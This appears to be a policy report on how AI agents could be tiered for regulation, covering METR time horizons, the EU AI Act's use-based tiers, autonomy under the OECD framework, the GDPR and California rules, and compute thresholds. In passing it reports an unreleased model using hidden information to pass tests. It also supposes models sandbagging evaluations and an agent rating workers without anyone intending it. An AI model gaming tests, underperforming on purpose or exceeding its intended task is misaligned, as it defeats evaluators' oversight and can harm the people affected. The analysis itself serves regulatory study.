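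A time horizon is based on how long tasks take people, not on how long an agent can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent with a two-hour horizon may still fail some two-hour tasks. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always completed about a third, never completed another third, and sometimes completed the rest.

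Horizons have grown quickly. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the metric, put OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes. On May 8, 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks, probably because too few of them are long. The tasks used for the original estimates ranged from one second to 16 hours, according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). To locate the 50 percent point, METR needs tasks that a model fails about half the time. Once a model completes most of the longest tasks, that point lies beyond the data, and a small change in the fitted curve can move it by many hours.

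Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published new METR results on November 20 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and warned that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. He takes these figures from another news report, so they are less certain than METR's own.

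Some critics think the horizons exaggerate what agents can do. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares them with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. Between June and October, the length of real tasks that agents at OpenAI completed with 80 percent success grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. METR accepts part of this criticism, saying that its tasks are "cleaner" than most real work and that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when a program scores it. The objection is weaker for harms such as hacking, where an attack either gains access or fails.

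The time horizon is useful to a regulator partly because a developer cannot lower it by changing an approval setting, such as adding a confirmation button. But the figure depends on the evaluator's choices. In January, METR (2026) re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks and got somewhat different values, though most were within the earlier margins of error. In March it corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its measurements. A rule with a threshold of, say, eight hours would have to specify the tasks, the scaffold and the version of the method.

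The test also takes time and skill. An evaluation usually lasts at least one to two weeks, partly because reviewers have to check suspicious runs for cheating. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR found an unreleased OpenAI model repeatedly using hidden information to complete its tests. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, has said that the organization struggles to hire enough researchers. If the law attached heavier duties to a long horizon, evaluators would also have to check whether models were performing below their ability.

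Evaluators can apply the test before release only if the developer gives them access. Anthropic gave METR access voluntarily for a different study, of how fast the company's models are improving. METR worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, with access to data about training and computing power, results from unreleased models and interviews with staff, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Anthropic had the right to remove confidential material from the published report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. A regulator would need a legal right to see such evidence, and the public might still have to trust the conclusion without seeing it.

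### Measuring generality

Morris and colleagues define generality as the range of tasks on which a system reaches a target level of performance, an influential definition that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel quote. To apply it, an assessor needs a list of tasks and a pass mark, and then counts the tasks the system passes.

The pass mark alone can change a model's generality level. Suppose an assessor tests a model in ten fields, and it scores at the 95th, 92nd, 85th, 70th, 60th, 55th, 52nd, 40th, 30th and 10th percentiles of skilled adults. The model passes in seven fields if the pass mark is the 50th percentile and in two if it is the 90th. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel reserve level 4 of their generality scale for agents that succeed in the majority of human cognitive fields, and level 3 for those that succeed in several different ones. If the ten fields stood for all human cognitive work, this model would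 be at level 4 with the lower pass mark and at level 3 with the higher one.

The list of tasks is a bigger problem, because there is no agreed catalog of human cognitive work. In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) found no standard set of methods for evaluating agents' characteristics and no widely accepted definition of an agent. They treat autonomy as one of five main dimensions and place generality under another, learning and adaptation.

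AI systems' abilities vary so much between tasks that a sample of tasks may not represent the rest. METR expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable work. Its November update found large differences even within AI research. According to Newsroom America, models continued to improve quickly on tasks with checkable answers, but when METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful. An assessor who sampled only tasks with checkable answers would overestimate how general the models are.

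A FLOP count avoids most of these problems. It is a single number that a developer can calculate from its own records, and it does not depend on which tasks an assessor has in mind. People can disagree about which computation to include, as with distillation, but a written accounting rule can settle that. These advantages help explain why the European Commission uses compute as a sign that a model is general-purpose, although compute does not directly measure breadth.

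Certifying that a system is narrow is harder still. A test can show that a model can do a task, but a failure may only mean that the assessor used a poor prompt or left out a necessary tool. The assessor would have to show that the system can't do any task outside its declared field, and repeat the work whenever the developer added tools. A developer could also train a general model to refuse requests outside its field, which would make it look narrow in tests without removing its other abilities.

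A regulator could reduce disagreement by setting a list of fields and pass marks in advance. Two laboratories with access to the finished model would then probably count similar numbers of passes. But developers would also know the list, and could hold a model's scores just below the pass mark in enough fields to keep it in the lower tier.

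## Use-based risk categories in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act mostly avoids having to measure autonomy and generality, because its tiers depend mainly on a system's intended purpose. This is the use that the provider describes in its instructions, marketing, sales materials and technical documents, including the context and conditions of that use. The provider has to classify the system before putting it on the market.

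Sorting by use makes sense because the same model can be harmless in one setting and have serious consequences in another. Qwen3-8B, the model behind Indeed's candidate scores, could also score films for a streaming service. Its size and training compute would be the same, but a wrong score would only waste someone's evening, not lose them a job interview.

Software that infers emotions from a person's voice can be legal or illegal depending on whose voice it is. The Act bans call centers from using it to analyze employees, except for medical or safety purposes. They may use it to analyze callers, but it then counts as a high-risk system, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). A program that judges only the tone of written text falls into neither category, because the words are not biometric data.

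The table shows the Act's tiers in order. The dates reflect the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act and entered into force on July 27, 2026.

| Tier | Trigger | Consequence | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices (Article 5) | A listed practice, such as social scoring | Ban | February 2, 2025; December 2, 2026 for sexual material |
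| High-risk products (Article 6(1), Annex I) | The system is a regulated product or its safety component | Full high-risk duties | August 2, 2028 |
| High-risk uses (Article 6(2), Annex III) | A listed use in one of eight areas | Full high-risk duties | December 2, 2027 |
| Transparency (Article 50) | The system interacts with people, generates content or reads certain personal traits | Notices and labels | August 2, 2026 |
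| Everything else | None of the above | No duties specific to the tier | – |

### Prohibited practices

The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine prohibited practices, including harmful manipulation, social scoring, predicting whether an individual will commit a crime, and indiscriminately collecting facial images from the internet to build recognition databases. A company that breaks a ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

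Most of these bans apply to a technique only in a particular use or place. For example, the police may use real-time remote face recognition in public places only in exceptional cases, such as the search for a missing person. If they use it to search recorded footage for a suspect, the Act classifies it as high-risk instead.

The ban that the Omnibus added covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider breaks the ban by selling a system intended for such material, or if its system foreseeably and reproducibly generates the material and lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. A general image generator can therefore fall under the ban even if its provider never offered it for this purpose.

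This part of the trigger depends on how a system behaves, which regulators can test. The European Parliament and Council explain that providers may still develop the technical ability to create the prohibited images, as long as they control that ability when they release the system. Users break the ban only if they create the prohibited material with the system.

### Products and safety components

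An AI system is high-risk under Article 6(1) if it is either a product covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I or a safety component of one, and if those laws require a third-party assessment of the product. Annex I includes laws on toys, lifts and medical devices.

The Omnibus changed the definition of "safety component" because the old one could have made too many systems high-risk. A component now has a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. For example, an AI system that detects a passenger between a lift's closing doors has a safety function. A system that decides which lift answers a call is not a safety component, even though it is part of a lift, because it only makes the service more efficient.

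The new definition also covers any component whose failure would endanger people or property, whatever its purpose. To classify a component, an engineer therefore has to work out what would happen if it failed, as well as read the provider's description.

The Omnibus moved machinery to a part of Annex I where most of the Act does not apply directly, and the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the EU's machinery rules by August 2, 2028. An AI safety system in a factory robot can still be high-risk, but machinery law will set out its manufacturer's detailed duties.

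### The eight listed areas

A system can also be high-risk without being part of a regulated product. Annex III lists specific uses in eight areas.

| Area | Examples of listed uses |
|---|---|
| Biometrics | Remote identification, emotion recognition |
| Critical infrastructure | Safety of road traffic and of water, gas and electricity supply |
| Education | Admissions, grading, detecting cheating |
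| Employment | Recruitment, managing workers |
| Essential services | Public benefits, credit scores, life and health insurance, emergency calls |
| Law enforcement | Reliability of evidence, risk of reoffending |
| Migration | Asylum and visa applications, risk assessment of travelers |
| Justice and democracy | Assisting judges, influencing elections |

Only the listed uses count, so operating in one of these areas is not enough. The Commission can amend the list under conditions set out in Article 7.

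Small differences in use can change how the Act classifies a system. At an automated border gate, software that compares a traveler's face with their passport photo only confirms their identity, so it is not a remote identification system. It becomes one if the gate also checks the face against a criminal database. A credit model is high-risk if the provider intends it to assess people, but not if it assesses only companies.

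A system's category can also depend on which organization uses it. An accounting firm that uses AI to meet its legal duty to detect money laundering is not acting for the police, so its software is not a law enforcement system. It could be one if the police had delegated the work to the firm.

These examples come from the draft guidelines that the European Commission published for consultation on May 19, 2026. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026* reports that the consultation closed on July 23 and that the Commission promised to adopt a final version by the end of the year. On November 12, Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) still described the guidance as a draft, so the Commission's positions on human involvement and AI agents may still change. Even the final guidelines will not be binding, because only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively.

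### The filter in Article 6(3)

A provider can exempt a system with a listed use from the high-risk tier if the system meets at least one of four conditions. The reasoning is that such a system typically does not materially influence a decision's outcome. The table shows how the European Commission interprets the conditions.

| Condition | May qualify | Goes too far |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Scoring or ranking the applications |
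| Improving the result of a completed human activity | Flagging contradictions in a finished decision | Proposing a substantially different decision |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions, or deviations from them | Comparing completed benefit checks with earlier ones for quality control | Replacing the earlier assessment without proper human review |
| Preparatory task | Finding legal provisions for an official who decides on benefits | Recommending a result in a particular case |

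The filter is not available for systems that profile people, which means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as reliability or performance at work. A tool that detects when recruiters depart from a company's past decisions could meet the third condition, but if it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics, it profiles them and stays high-risk. Merely grouping people by age or height is not necessarily profiling.

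On the Commission's reading, a provider only has to show that one of the conditions applies, even if some risk remains. There is no separate risk assessment, so a provider cannot choose a convenient method of calculating risk. This leaves less room for the "risk hacking" that Gasiola and colleagues expect. A provider can still describe a task as narrower than it is, and no authority has to approve the description in advance.

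A provider that uses the filter must document its assessment and register the system in an EU database. National authorities can request the assessment, reclassify the system, and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules.

### Transparency duties and the remainder

Article 50 attaches duties to what a system does, in whatever field it works. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Transparency* describes four of them:

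- Providers of systems that interact directly with people must ensure that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious.
- Providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text must mark the output in a machine-readable way.
- Deployers of emotion recognition or biometric categorization must inform the people exposed to it.
- Deployers must disclose deepfakes and certain AI-generated texts on matters of public interest.

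These duties can apply in addition to the high-risk ones. The call center that analyzes its callers' emotions would have to tell them that it does so, and the system it uses would have to meet the high-risk requirements. Providers of generators that were on the market before August 2, 2026 have until December 2, 2026 to start marking their output.

Disclosure is a light duty with limited effect. Jones Walker's *Label Me This* (2026) points out that a label tells readers how the content was made, not whether it is true. People who use AI for fraud are also the least likely to label their content.

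Most AI systems belong to none of these categories, according to National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*. All providers and deployers must still take measures to support AI literacy among their staff, and separate rules for general-purpose models may apply to the developer of the model inside a system.

### The postponed dates and older systems

The high-risk rules were originally due to apply from August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and from August 2027 for the products in Annex I. The Omnibus postponed these dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, respectively, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025 and had since published only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk systems. The new dates are fixed,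 so the rules will apply then even if the remaining standards are late.

A provider's duties also depend on when it first sells a system. If a company puts a recruitment tool on the market in November 2027, the high-risk rules will not apply to the tool unless the company significantly changes its design after December 2. The company can keep selling new copies of the unchanged tool. A competitor that puts an identical tool on the market in January 2028 must meet all the requirements. Older systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design has not changed.

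Companies that regularly redesign their agents may lose this exemption quickly, although the Omnibus does not specify which updates count as a significant change in design.

### A CV-ranking tool with and without a recruiter

An employer receives 400 applications for a job. A tool scores and ranks them, and a recruiter reads the top 20 and decides whom to interview. Recruitment is a listed use, so the tool is high-risk unless the filter exempts it.

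None of the four conditions for an exemption applies. Ranking candidates is not a narrow procedural task, and there is no completed human assessment for the tool to improve or compare with earlier ones. Evaluating individual candidates is more than a preparatory task. The tool also profiles candidates, because it uses personal data to predict how well they would do a job, and profiling alone rules out an exemption.

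A provider cannot take a system out of the high-risk tier simply by requiring a person, such as a recruiter, to approve its output. The European Commission argues that human involvement cannot change a system's purpose, so it does not affect whether the system has a listed use. Human involvement can matter for the filter, but only as evidence that the system's task is procedural or preparatory, or merely improves completed human work.

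The example supports this position because the recruiter makes the final choice but never looks at 380 of the 400 applications. For those candidates, the tool has in effect decided. If it confuses neighboring grades as often as Indeed's model does, a suitable candidate could easily end up just below the top 20.

According to Legal 500, the key question is how much the system actually influences employment decisions. This fairly describes the reasoning behind the filter, but under the draft guidelines the first step depends only on the system's intended purpose.

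If the employer removes the recruiter and lets the tool send invitations and rejections itself, the tool becomes far more autonomous but stays in the high-risk tier. The change affects compliance, because Article 14 requires high-risk systems to allow for human oversight and the provider would have to give someone a way to supervise the tool's decisions.

By contrast, a program that files applications by vacancy and returns incomplete forms could be exempt even if nobody supervised it. In these examples, the more autonomous program has lighter duties because it does not evaluate candidates.

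### The same task in a general office agent

The employer might instead ask a general office agent to rank the 400 applications. The provider sells this agent for work with email, spreadsheets and documents, and the agent's classification depends on how the provider presents it. The table applies the test from the European Commission's general principles.

| Provider's presentation | Likely result |
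|---|---|
| The agent handles any office task, with no limits on use | High-risk, because the intended purpose includes recruitment |
| The terms of service exclude recruitment, but an advertisement shows the agent choosing candidates | High-risk, because the advertisement promotes the excluded use |
| All materials clearly and consistently exclude recruitment and other high-risk uses | Not high-risk when sold |

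In the last case, the employer may take on the duties of a provider, because Article 25 gives those duties to anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk. They include the conformity assessment and technical documentation, which an ordinary employer would struggle to produce for an agent that another company built.

The provider could not avoid the high-risk tier by dividing the work among several agents. One agent might extract qualifications from the CVs, a second compare them with the job description and a third rank the results. Because together they serve a high-risk purpose, the Commission would assess them as a single system, even if one of them would qualify for the filter on its own. An agent that only books interviews with candidates the recruiter has already chosen could remain outside the tier, provided it is separable from the others and does not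 influence the selection.

### Agents whose uses nobody can fix in advance

Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) object that an agent's uses cannot be fixed in advance. The Act requires a provider to state a purpose before sale, but the user of a general agent sets its goals later, and the agent chooses many of the steps. Customers will soon go beyond a narrowly described purpose, while a description broad enough to cover everything they might do gives little information about the risks.

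The draft guidelines partly answer this objection. A provider does not have to foresee each task, because a system offered for almost everything counts as intended for high-risk uses too. The rule also prevents a company from advertising an agent for every kind of work while disclaiming the risky kinds in its terms of service.

However, this answer brings capability into a trigger that is supposed to depend on use. The Commission would count high-risk uses as intended particularly where the system's capabilities make them feasible and reasonably foreseeable. The Act defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as outside the intended purpose. A provider could therefore argue in court that the Commission has replaced a test of what the provider offers with a test of what the system can do. The Commission could reply that capability matters only if the provider has not clearly limited the system's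 use.

The rule could also cover very many products. Many general assistants can rank CVs, grade essays and assess loan applications. Unless their providers exclude such uses, these assistants would be high-risk even when customers use them only to write emails. Providers therefore have a strong reason to exclude these uses consistently, which would leave customers responsible for any high-risk use.

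It is also unclear when a customer changes an agent's purpose. An employer that builds its whole recruitment process around a general agent has presumably done so. A manager who asks the agent just once to compare ten applicants is a harder case. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which may clarify this.

The draft is least helpful when an agent begins a listed use on its own. For example, a manager might ask an agent to reduce overtime in a warehouse, and the agent might start rating the workers and assigning shifts by their scores. Managing workers is a listed use, but perhaps neither the provider nor the manager intended the agent to do it. The rule on linked agents does not resolve this, because it also depends on an intended purpose.

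Lawmakers could borrow from the new ban on generating intimate images and treat an agent as high-risk if it foreseeably carries out a listed use and its provider lacks adequate safeguards to prevent that use. A regulator could then classify the agent by testing its behavior, but would need a realistic set of tasks for each of the eight areas.

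## Autonomy as a factor in the EU AI Act, the OECD framework and data protection law

The EU AI Act sorts systems into tiers mainly by purpose, but it also uses autonomy to help define AI, to adjust the oversight that a high-risk system needs, and to guide decisions about which uses belong on the high-risk list. None of these provisions makes a system high-risk simply because it is autonomous. Data protection law goes further, because the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and California's privacy rules impose some duties that apply only if no person takes a real part in a decision.

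| Provision | Role of autonomy | Meaning of autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 3(1) | Part of the definition of an AI system | Design and capability |
| OECD classification framework | Four-level descriptive scale | Design or actual use |
| AI Act, Article 14(3) | Affects how much oversight a high-risk system needs | Not specified |
| AI Act, Article 7(2)(d) | One criterion for listing a high-risk use | How systems act, and whether people can override them |
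| GDPR, Article 22 | Trigger | Actual use |
| California's automated-decision rules | Trigger | Actual use |

### A definition that nearly every AI system meets

Under Article 3(1) of the EU AI Act, software counts as an AI system if it infers from its input how to produce predictions, decisions or other outputs and is "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy". According to Recital 12, this means that AI systems have "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement" and some ability to operate without human intervention.

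A system needs very little independence to meet the autonomy condition in the EU AI Act's definition of an AI system. Under the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), the system only has to produce an output that no person controlled by hand or specified exactly, even if someone had to type in the input. The condition excludes only systems that people operate entirely by hand. A model that scores one CV on request meets it, as does an agent that runs a whole recruitment process.

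The requirement to infer excludes more software than the requirement of autonomy does. For example, the guidelines exclude ordinary spreadsheets and a program that predicts tomorrow's temperature from last week's average from the Act's definition of an AI system. They also exclude chess programs that search through possible moves using fixed rules, even though such programs can play a whole game without help.

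Meeting the definition has few consequences by itself, because most AI systems belong to none of the Act's stricter tiers.

In 2023, the OECD changed its definition of an AI system, which closely resembles the Act's, to state only that different systems vary in their levels of autonomy. It explained that the earlier phrase, "operate with varying levels", could be misread as describing a single system whose autonomy changes over time. The EU kept the phrase, and that reading fits many agents well, because a user can raise an agent's autonomy by switching off an approval step. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that the Act's definition covers both agents that ask for confirmation before every action and agents that never ask.

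The OECD's explanatory memorandum describes autonomy as the degree to which a system can learn or act without human involvement after people have delegated a process to it. It does not divide autonomy into levels. *What is AI?*, the OECD's summary of the memorandum, notes that the definition of an AI system deliberately includes both simple and complex systems, and that even a simple one may carry risk. Countries may need further criteria to apply the definition in a particular context, and the OECD leaves those regulatory choices to them.

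### The OECD's four levels of action autonomy

The OECD has a scale of autonomy in a separate framework for classifying AI systems. The framework has more than 30 criteria in five groups: the people affected, the economic context, the data, the model and the task (OECD, 2022). One criterion, action autonomy, concerns how independently a system acts and what role people play. The OECD (2021) set out four levels of action autonomy while consulting on the framework. The table applies them to an agent that rejects job applicants.

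| Action autonomy | Human role | When the system acts on its output | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Human support | Never | The agent shows a score, and a recruiter decides what to do |
| Low | In the loop | If a person agrees | The agent drafts a rejection and sends it once the recruiter approves |
| Medium | On the loop | Unless a person objects | The agent sends the rejection after an hour if nobody stops it |
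| High | Out of the loop | Without human involvement | The agent sends the rejection immediately |

This scale considers only who must act before an output takes effect, not who did the planning, so it avoids a problem with the levels that Feng and colleagues base on the user's role. Its boundaries can still be unclear. In a presentation of the framework, the OECD (2022) rated the text generator GPT-3 "low" because a person has to do something with the text, but a program that cannot act on its own output would seem to belong at "none".

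An agent can also have different levels of autonomy for different actions. It might book interviews without asking anyone but need approval to reject a candidate. A single rating for the whole agent would hide this difference, so a legal tier would need either a rule for combining the levels or a separate rating for each kind of action.

None of the four levels creates a legal duty. The OECD intended the framework to describe systems, and suggests using it for inventories, incident reports and risk assessments. Nannini and colleagues report that an OECD publication from February 2026 recommends distinguishing agents by autonomy, adaptiveness, field and scale of impact. Like the 2022 framework, it treats autonomy as one part of a system's profile.

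### Oversight in proportion to autonomy

Under Article 14 of the AI Act, a system's level of autonomy affects the human oversight it must have, but only if the system is already classed as high-risk. Oversight measures must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use", according to the European Commission's *Article 14* page. The provider can build these measures into the system or specify them for the deployer to carry out. Where appropriate, the people overseeing the system must be able to monitor it, interpret its output, override it and stop it.

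For example, a provider might design a CV-ranking tool for a recruiter who checks every recommendation. Oversight would then depend largely on whether the recruiter can see the reasons for each score. If the tool sends rejections by itself, no recruiter checks them first, so the provider might instead limit the number of rejections per hour, alert someone to unusual patterns and make rejections easy to reverse.

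Article 14 does not define levels of autonomy or assign measures to them. Its most specific requirement depends on use. Before a deployer acts on a match from a remote biometric identification system, at least two competent people must separately confirm the match, although EU or national law can waive this for police and border authorities. Technical standards may add detail about autonomy. Nannini and colleagues report that a draft risk management standard requires providers to consider a system's level of autonomy when identifying its risks. The standard was still a working draft in January 2026.

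Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that the Act's approach to oversight suits agents badly because they are meant to work largely without people. This is a real difficulty because customers buy an agent to avoid checking every step, while Article 14 appears to demand more oversight as the agent becomes more independent. A provider could let the agent take reversible steps alone and require approval for serious ones. That is feasible for a recruiting agent, whose serious steps are fairly easy to list, but much harder for a general office agent that chooses its own methods.

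### Autonomy as a reason to list a use

The European Commission can add uses to the high-risk list in Annex III if they are at least as risky as the uses already on it. When it assesses the risk, it must consider "the extent to which the AI system acts autonomously" and whether a person could override a decision or recommendation that may lead to harm. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the current text of this requirement, Article 7(2)(d).

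Autonomy is one of 11 criteria in Article 7, which does not specify how much weight it has. Others include how widely people use the system, how severe the harm could be and how easily someone could reverse the outcome. The Commission must consider the same criteria before it removes a use from the list, so strong human control could also help justify removal.

The Commission can add high-risk uses only within the eight areas the Act already lists. Share trading falls within none of them, so the Commission could not add it, however autonomous trading agents became. Parliament and the Council would have to amend the Act to include it.

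The criterion also applies to a type of use, not to individual products. Suppose the Commission added a new use in education to the list because most systems used for it acted alone. A system that left every decision to a teacher would still have a listed use because, under the Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement does not change a system's purpose.

Autonomy can matter more directly for general-purpose models. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* page says that a model's level of autonomy or use of tools can be decisive when the Commission designates a systemic-risk model. It adds that the Act does not treat agents as a separate category and that the Commission's thinking about them is still preliminary.

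### Decisions based solely on automated processing

The GDPR uses a lack of human involvement as a trigger. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing of their data if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorized by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organization must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

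Whether Article 22 of the GDPR applies depends on how an organization makes a decision in practice. It can cover scoring software at one company but not the same software at another, depending on what staff do with the score. The GDPR's recitals give online recruitment without human intervention as an example, and Nannini and colleagues include Article 22 among the rules for recruitment agents.

In the earlier example, the recruiter reads only the top 20 of 400 ranked applications. The employer has probably rejected the other 380 applicants by automated processing alone, even though a person takes part in the recruitment as a whole.

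The Court of Justice of the EU considered a less obvious case in its SCHUFA judgment (C-634/21) of December 7, 2023. SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sends the scores to banks and other businesses. After a lender refused a woman credit, she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA gave her only general information and maintained that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions. If so, Article 22 did not apply to the score.

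The Court of Justice held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the business receiving it "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse consumer loans in almost all cases. The Court of Justice reasoned that SCHUFA's reading would leave a gap in protection, because the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated and SCHUFA would have no duty to explain it.

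After the SCHUFA ruling, a company cannot avoid Article 22 simply by leaving the final step to someone else. But the Court set no numerical threshold for "draws strongly", and a company that sells scores may not know how heavily each customer relies on them. A firm that scores job candidates for many employers might face the same argument as SCHUFA, and its duties could then depend on how heavily those employers rely on its scores. In November 2025 the Commission proposed making the contract exception easier to use while keeping the word "solely".

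### California's definition of human involvement

California's privacy regulator has written a more detailed test. Its rules on automated decision-making technology cover technology that processes personal information and replaces, or "substantially replaces", human decision-making. The second phrase means that a business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. A reviewer counts as human involvement only if the reviewer

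- knows how to interpret and use the output,
- analyzes the output together with any other relevant information, and
- has the authority to make or change the decision.

The duties apply to significant decisions about finance, housing, education, employment and health care. From January 1, 2027, businesses that use the technology for such decisions must tell people beforehand, explain the technology's role on request and, with some exceptions, let people opt out.

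An earlier draft also covered technology that "substantially facilitated" a human decision, for example by producing a score that the reviewer treated as a key factor. The regulator removed this phrase in 2025. The draft would probably have covered the ranking tool even for the 20 applicants whose files the recruiter read. The final rules do not cover those 20 decisions if the recruiter is properly qualified and studies the files. California's separate rules on employment discrimination do apply to software that only facilitates a decision, so the same tool can be subject to one set of the state's rules but not the other.

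An auditor can check some of these conditions in advance, such as whether the reviewer is trained and can change the result. Checking whether the reviewer analyzed a particular case is much harder. A recruiter who has to approve 400 recommendations in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each.

### Nominal human review

If a duty applies only when no person is involved, a company can try to avoid it by having someone click "approve". European data protection authorities have long held that a token review is not enough and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this idea to Uber, which had blocked drivers' accounts after software flagged suspected fraud. Uber said employees had reviewed the cases, but the court considered their role little more than symbolic.

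Even reviewers with real authority may follow the machine too readily, a tendency known as automation bias. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80 percent of scans correctly when the suggestion was right, but only about 20 percent when it was wrong. Among the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82 percent to about 46 percent.

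Results from hiring are similar. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues had people choose job candidates in experiments with 528 participants and simulated AI recommendations. Without recommendations, participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the recommendations favored one race, participants favored it too, in up to 90 percent of cases. Participants in these experiments had less at stake than real employers, but records from actual use show similar deference to software. Polish job centers once used a program to sort unemployed people into groups that determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the result but did so in fewer than one in 100 cases, according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group.

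Human review can work when reviewers have information besides the software's output. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), studied a US child welfare service where a technical fault had caused the software to display some incorrect risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow the software's recommendation when the score was wrong. They had other information about the families, so the finding supports California's requirement that a reviewer consider more than the output.

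A high rate of agreement does not prove that review is nominal. If a tool is right in 95 of 100 cases, a perfect reviewer agrees with it 95 times and someone who approves everything agrees 100 times. A regulator could tell them apart by adding cases with known errors, as the mammography experiment did, because only the perfect reviewer would catch them. The test is practical, but it works only once the system is in use, and a company would have to repeat it as staff and workloads changed.

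The AI Act takes a milder approach to automation bias, requiring that a high-risk system enable its overseers to "remain aware" of it. But knowing about a bias does not necessarily prevent it. *Exploring Article 14 of the EU AI Proposal* (2022) criticized the original proposal for paying little attention to the overseers' responsibilities and warned that Article 14 might fail in organizations such as police departments.

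### Building autonomy tiers from existing law

Lawmakers who wanted tiers based on autonomy could borrow the OECD's four levels and apply them to each kind of action an agent takes. California's three conditions could then determine whether an approval counts. An agent whose reviewer only clicks "approve" would be "out of the loop", whatever its settings. Article 14 is a precedent for increasing duties as autonomy rises.

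Such tiers would depend on actual use, so the deployer would have to do much of the classifying, and an agent could change tier if a company cut its review staff. Regulators could not use these tiers to apply the training duties that the Future of Life Institute proposes for RT-2 and RT-3, because nobody knows during training how closely future customers will supervise the system. They would need a measure of capability for those duties, which none of these laws provides.

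The two laws that use autonomy as a trigger also cover only decisions about individuals, such as whether someone gets a loan or a job. They would not cover an agent that deletes a company's files or breaks into another firm's network, even if it acted without human involvement. Extending the trigger to such agents would require replacing "significant decisions" with a new list of serious actions.

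Existing law offers no precedent for imposing strict duties solely because a system is autonomous. Article 22 of the GDPR applies only to decisions that significantly affect a person, California's rules only to significant decisions, and Article 14 of the AI Act only to high-risk systems. A program that chooses the next song for a listener has high action autonomy on the OECD's scale, but none of these provisions would normally apply to it.

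## The EU's compute threshold for general-purpose models

The EU AI Act has separate rules for the models inside AI systems. It classifies these models in two steps, mainly by the computing power used to train them.

| | General-purpose model | Systemic-risk model |
|---|---|---|
| Legal test | Significant generality and competence in a wide range of distinct tasks | Capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or an equivalent impact |
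| Compute figure | More than 10^23 FLOP | More than 10^25 FLOP |
| Source of the figure | Non-binding Commission guidelines | Article 51 of the Act |
| Effect of the figure | Indication, with exceptions both ways | Presumption that the provider may contest |
| Duties | Technical documentation, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy, a public summary of training data | The same, plus notification, model evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reports and cybersecurity |

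The duties have applied since August 2, 2025, although providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2, 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to enforce the duties since August 2, 2026. It can demand access to a model and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

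### The first step: 10^23 FLOP

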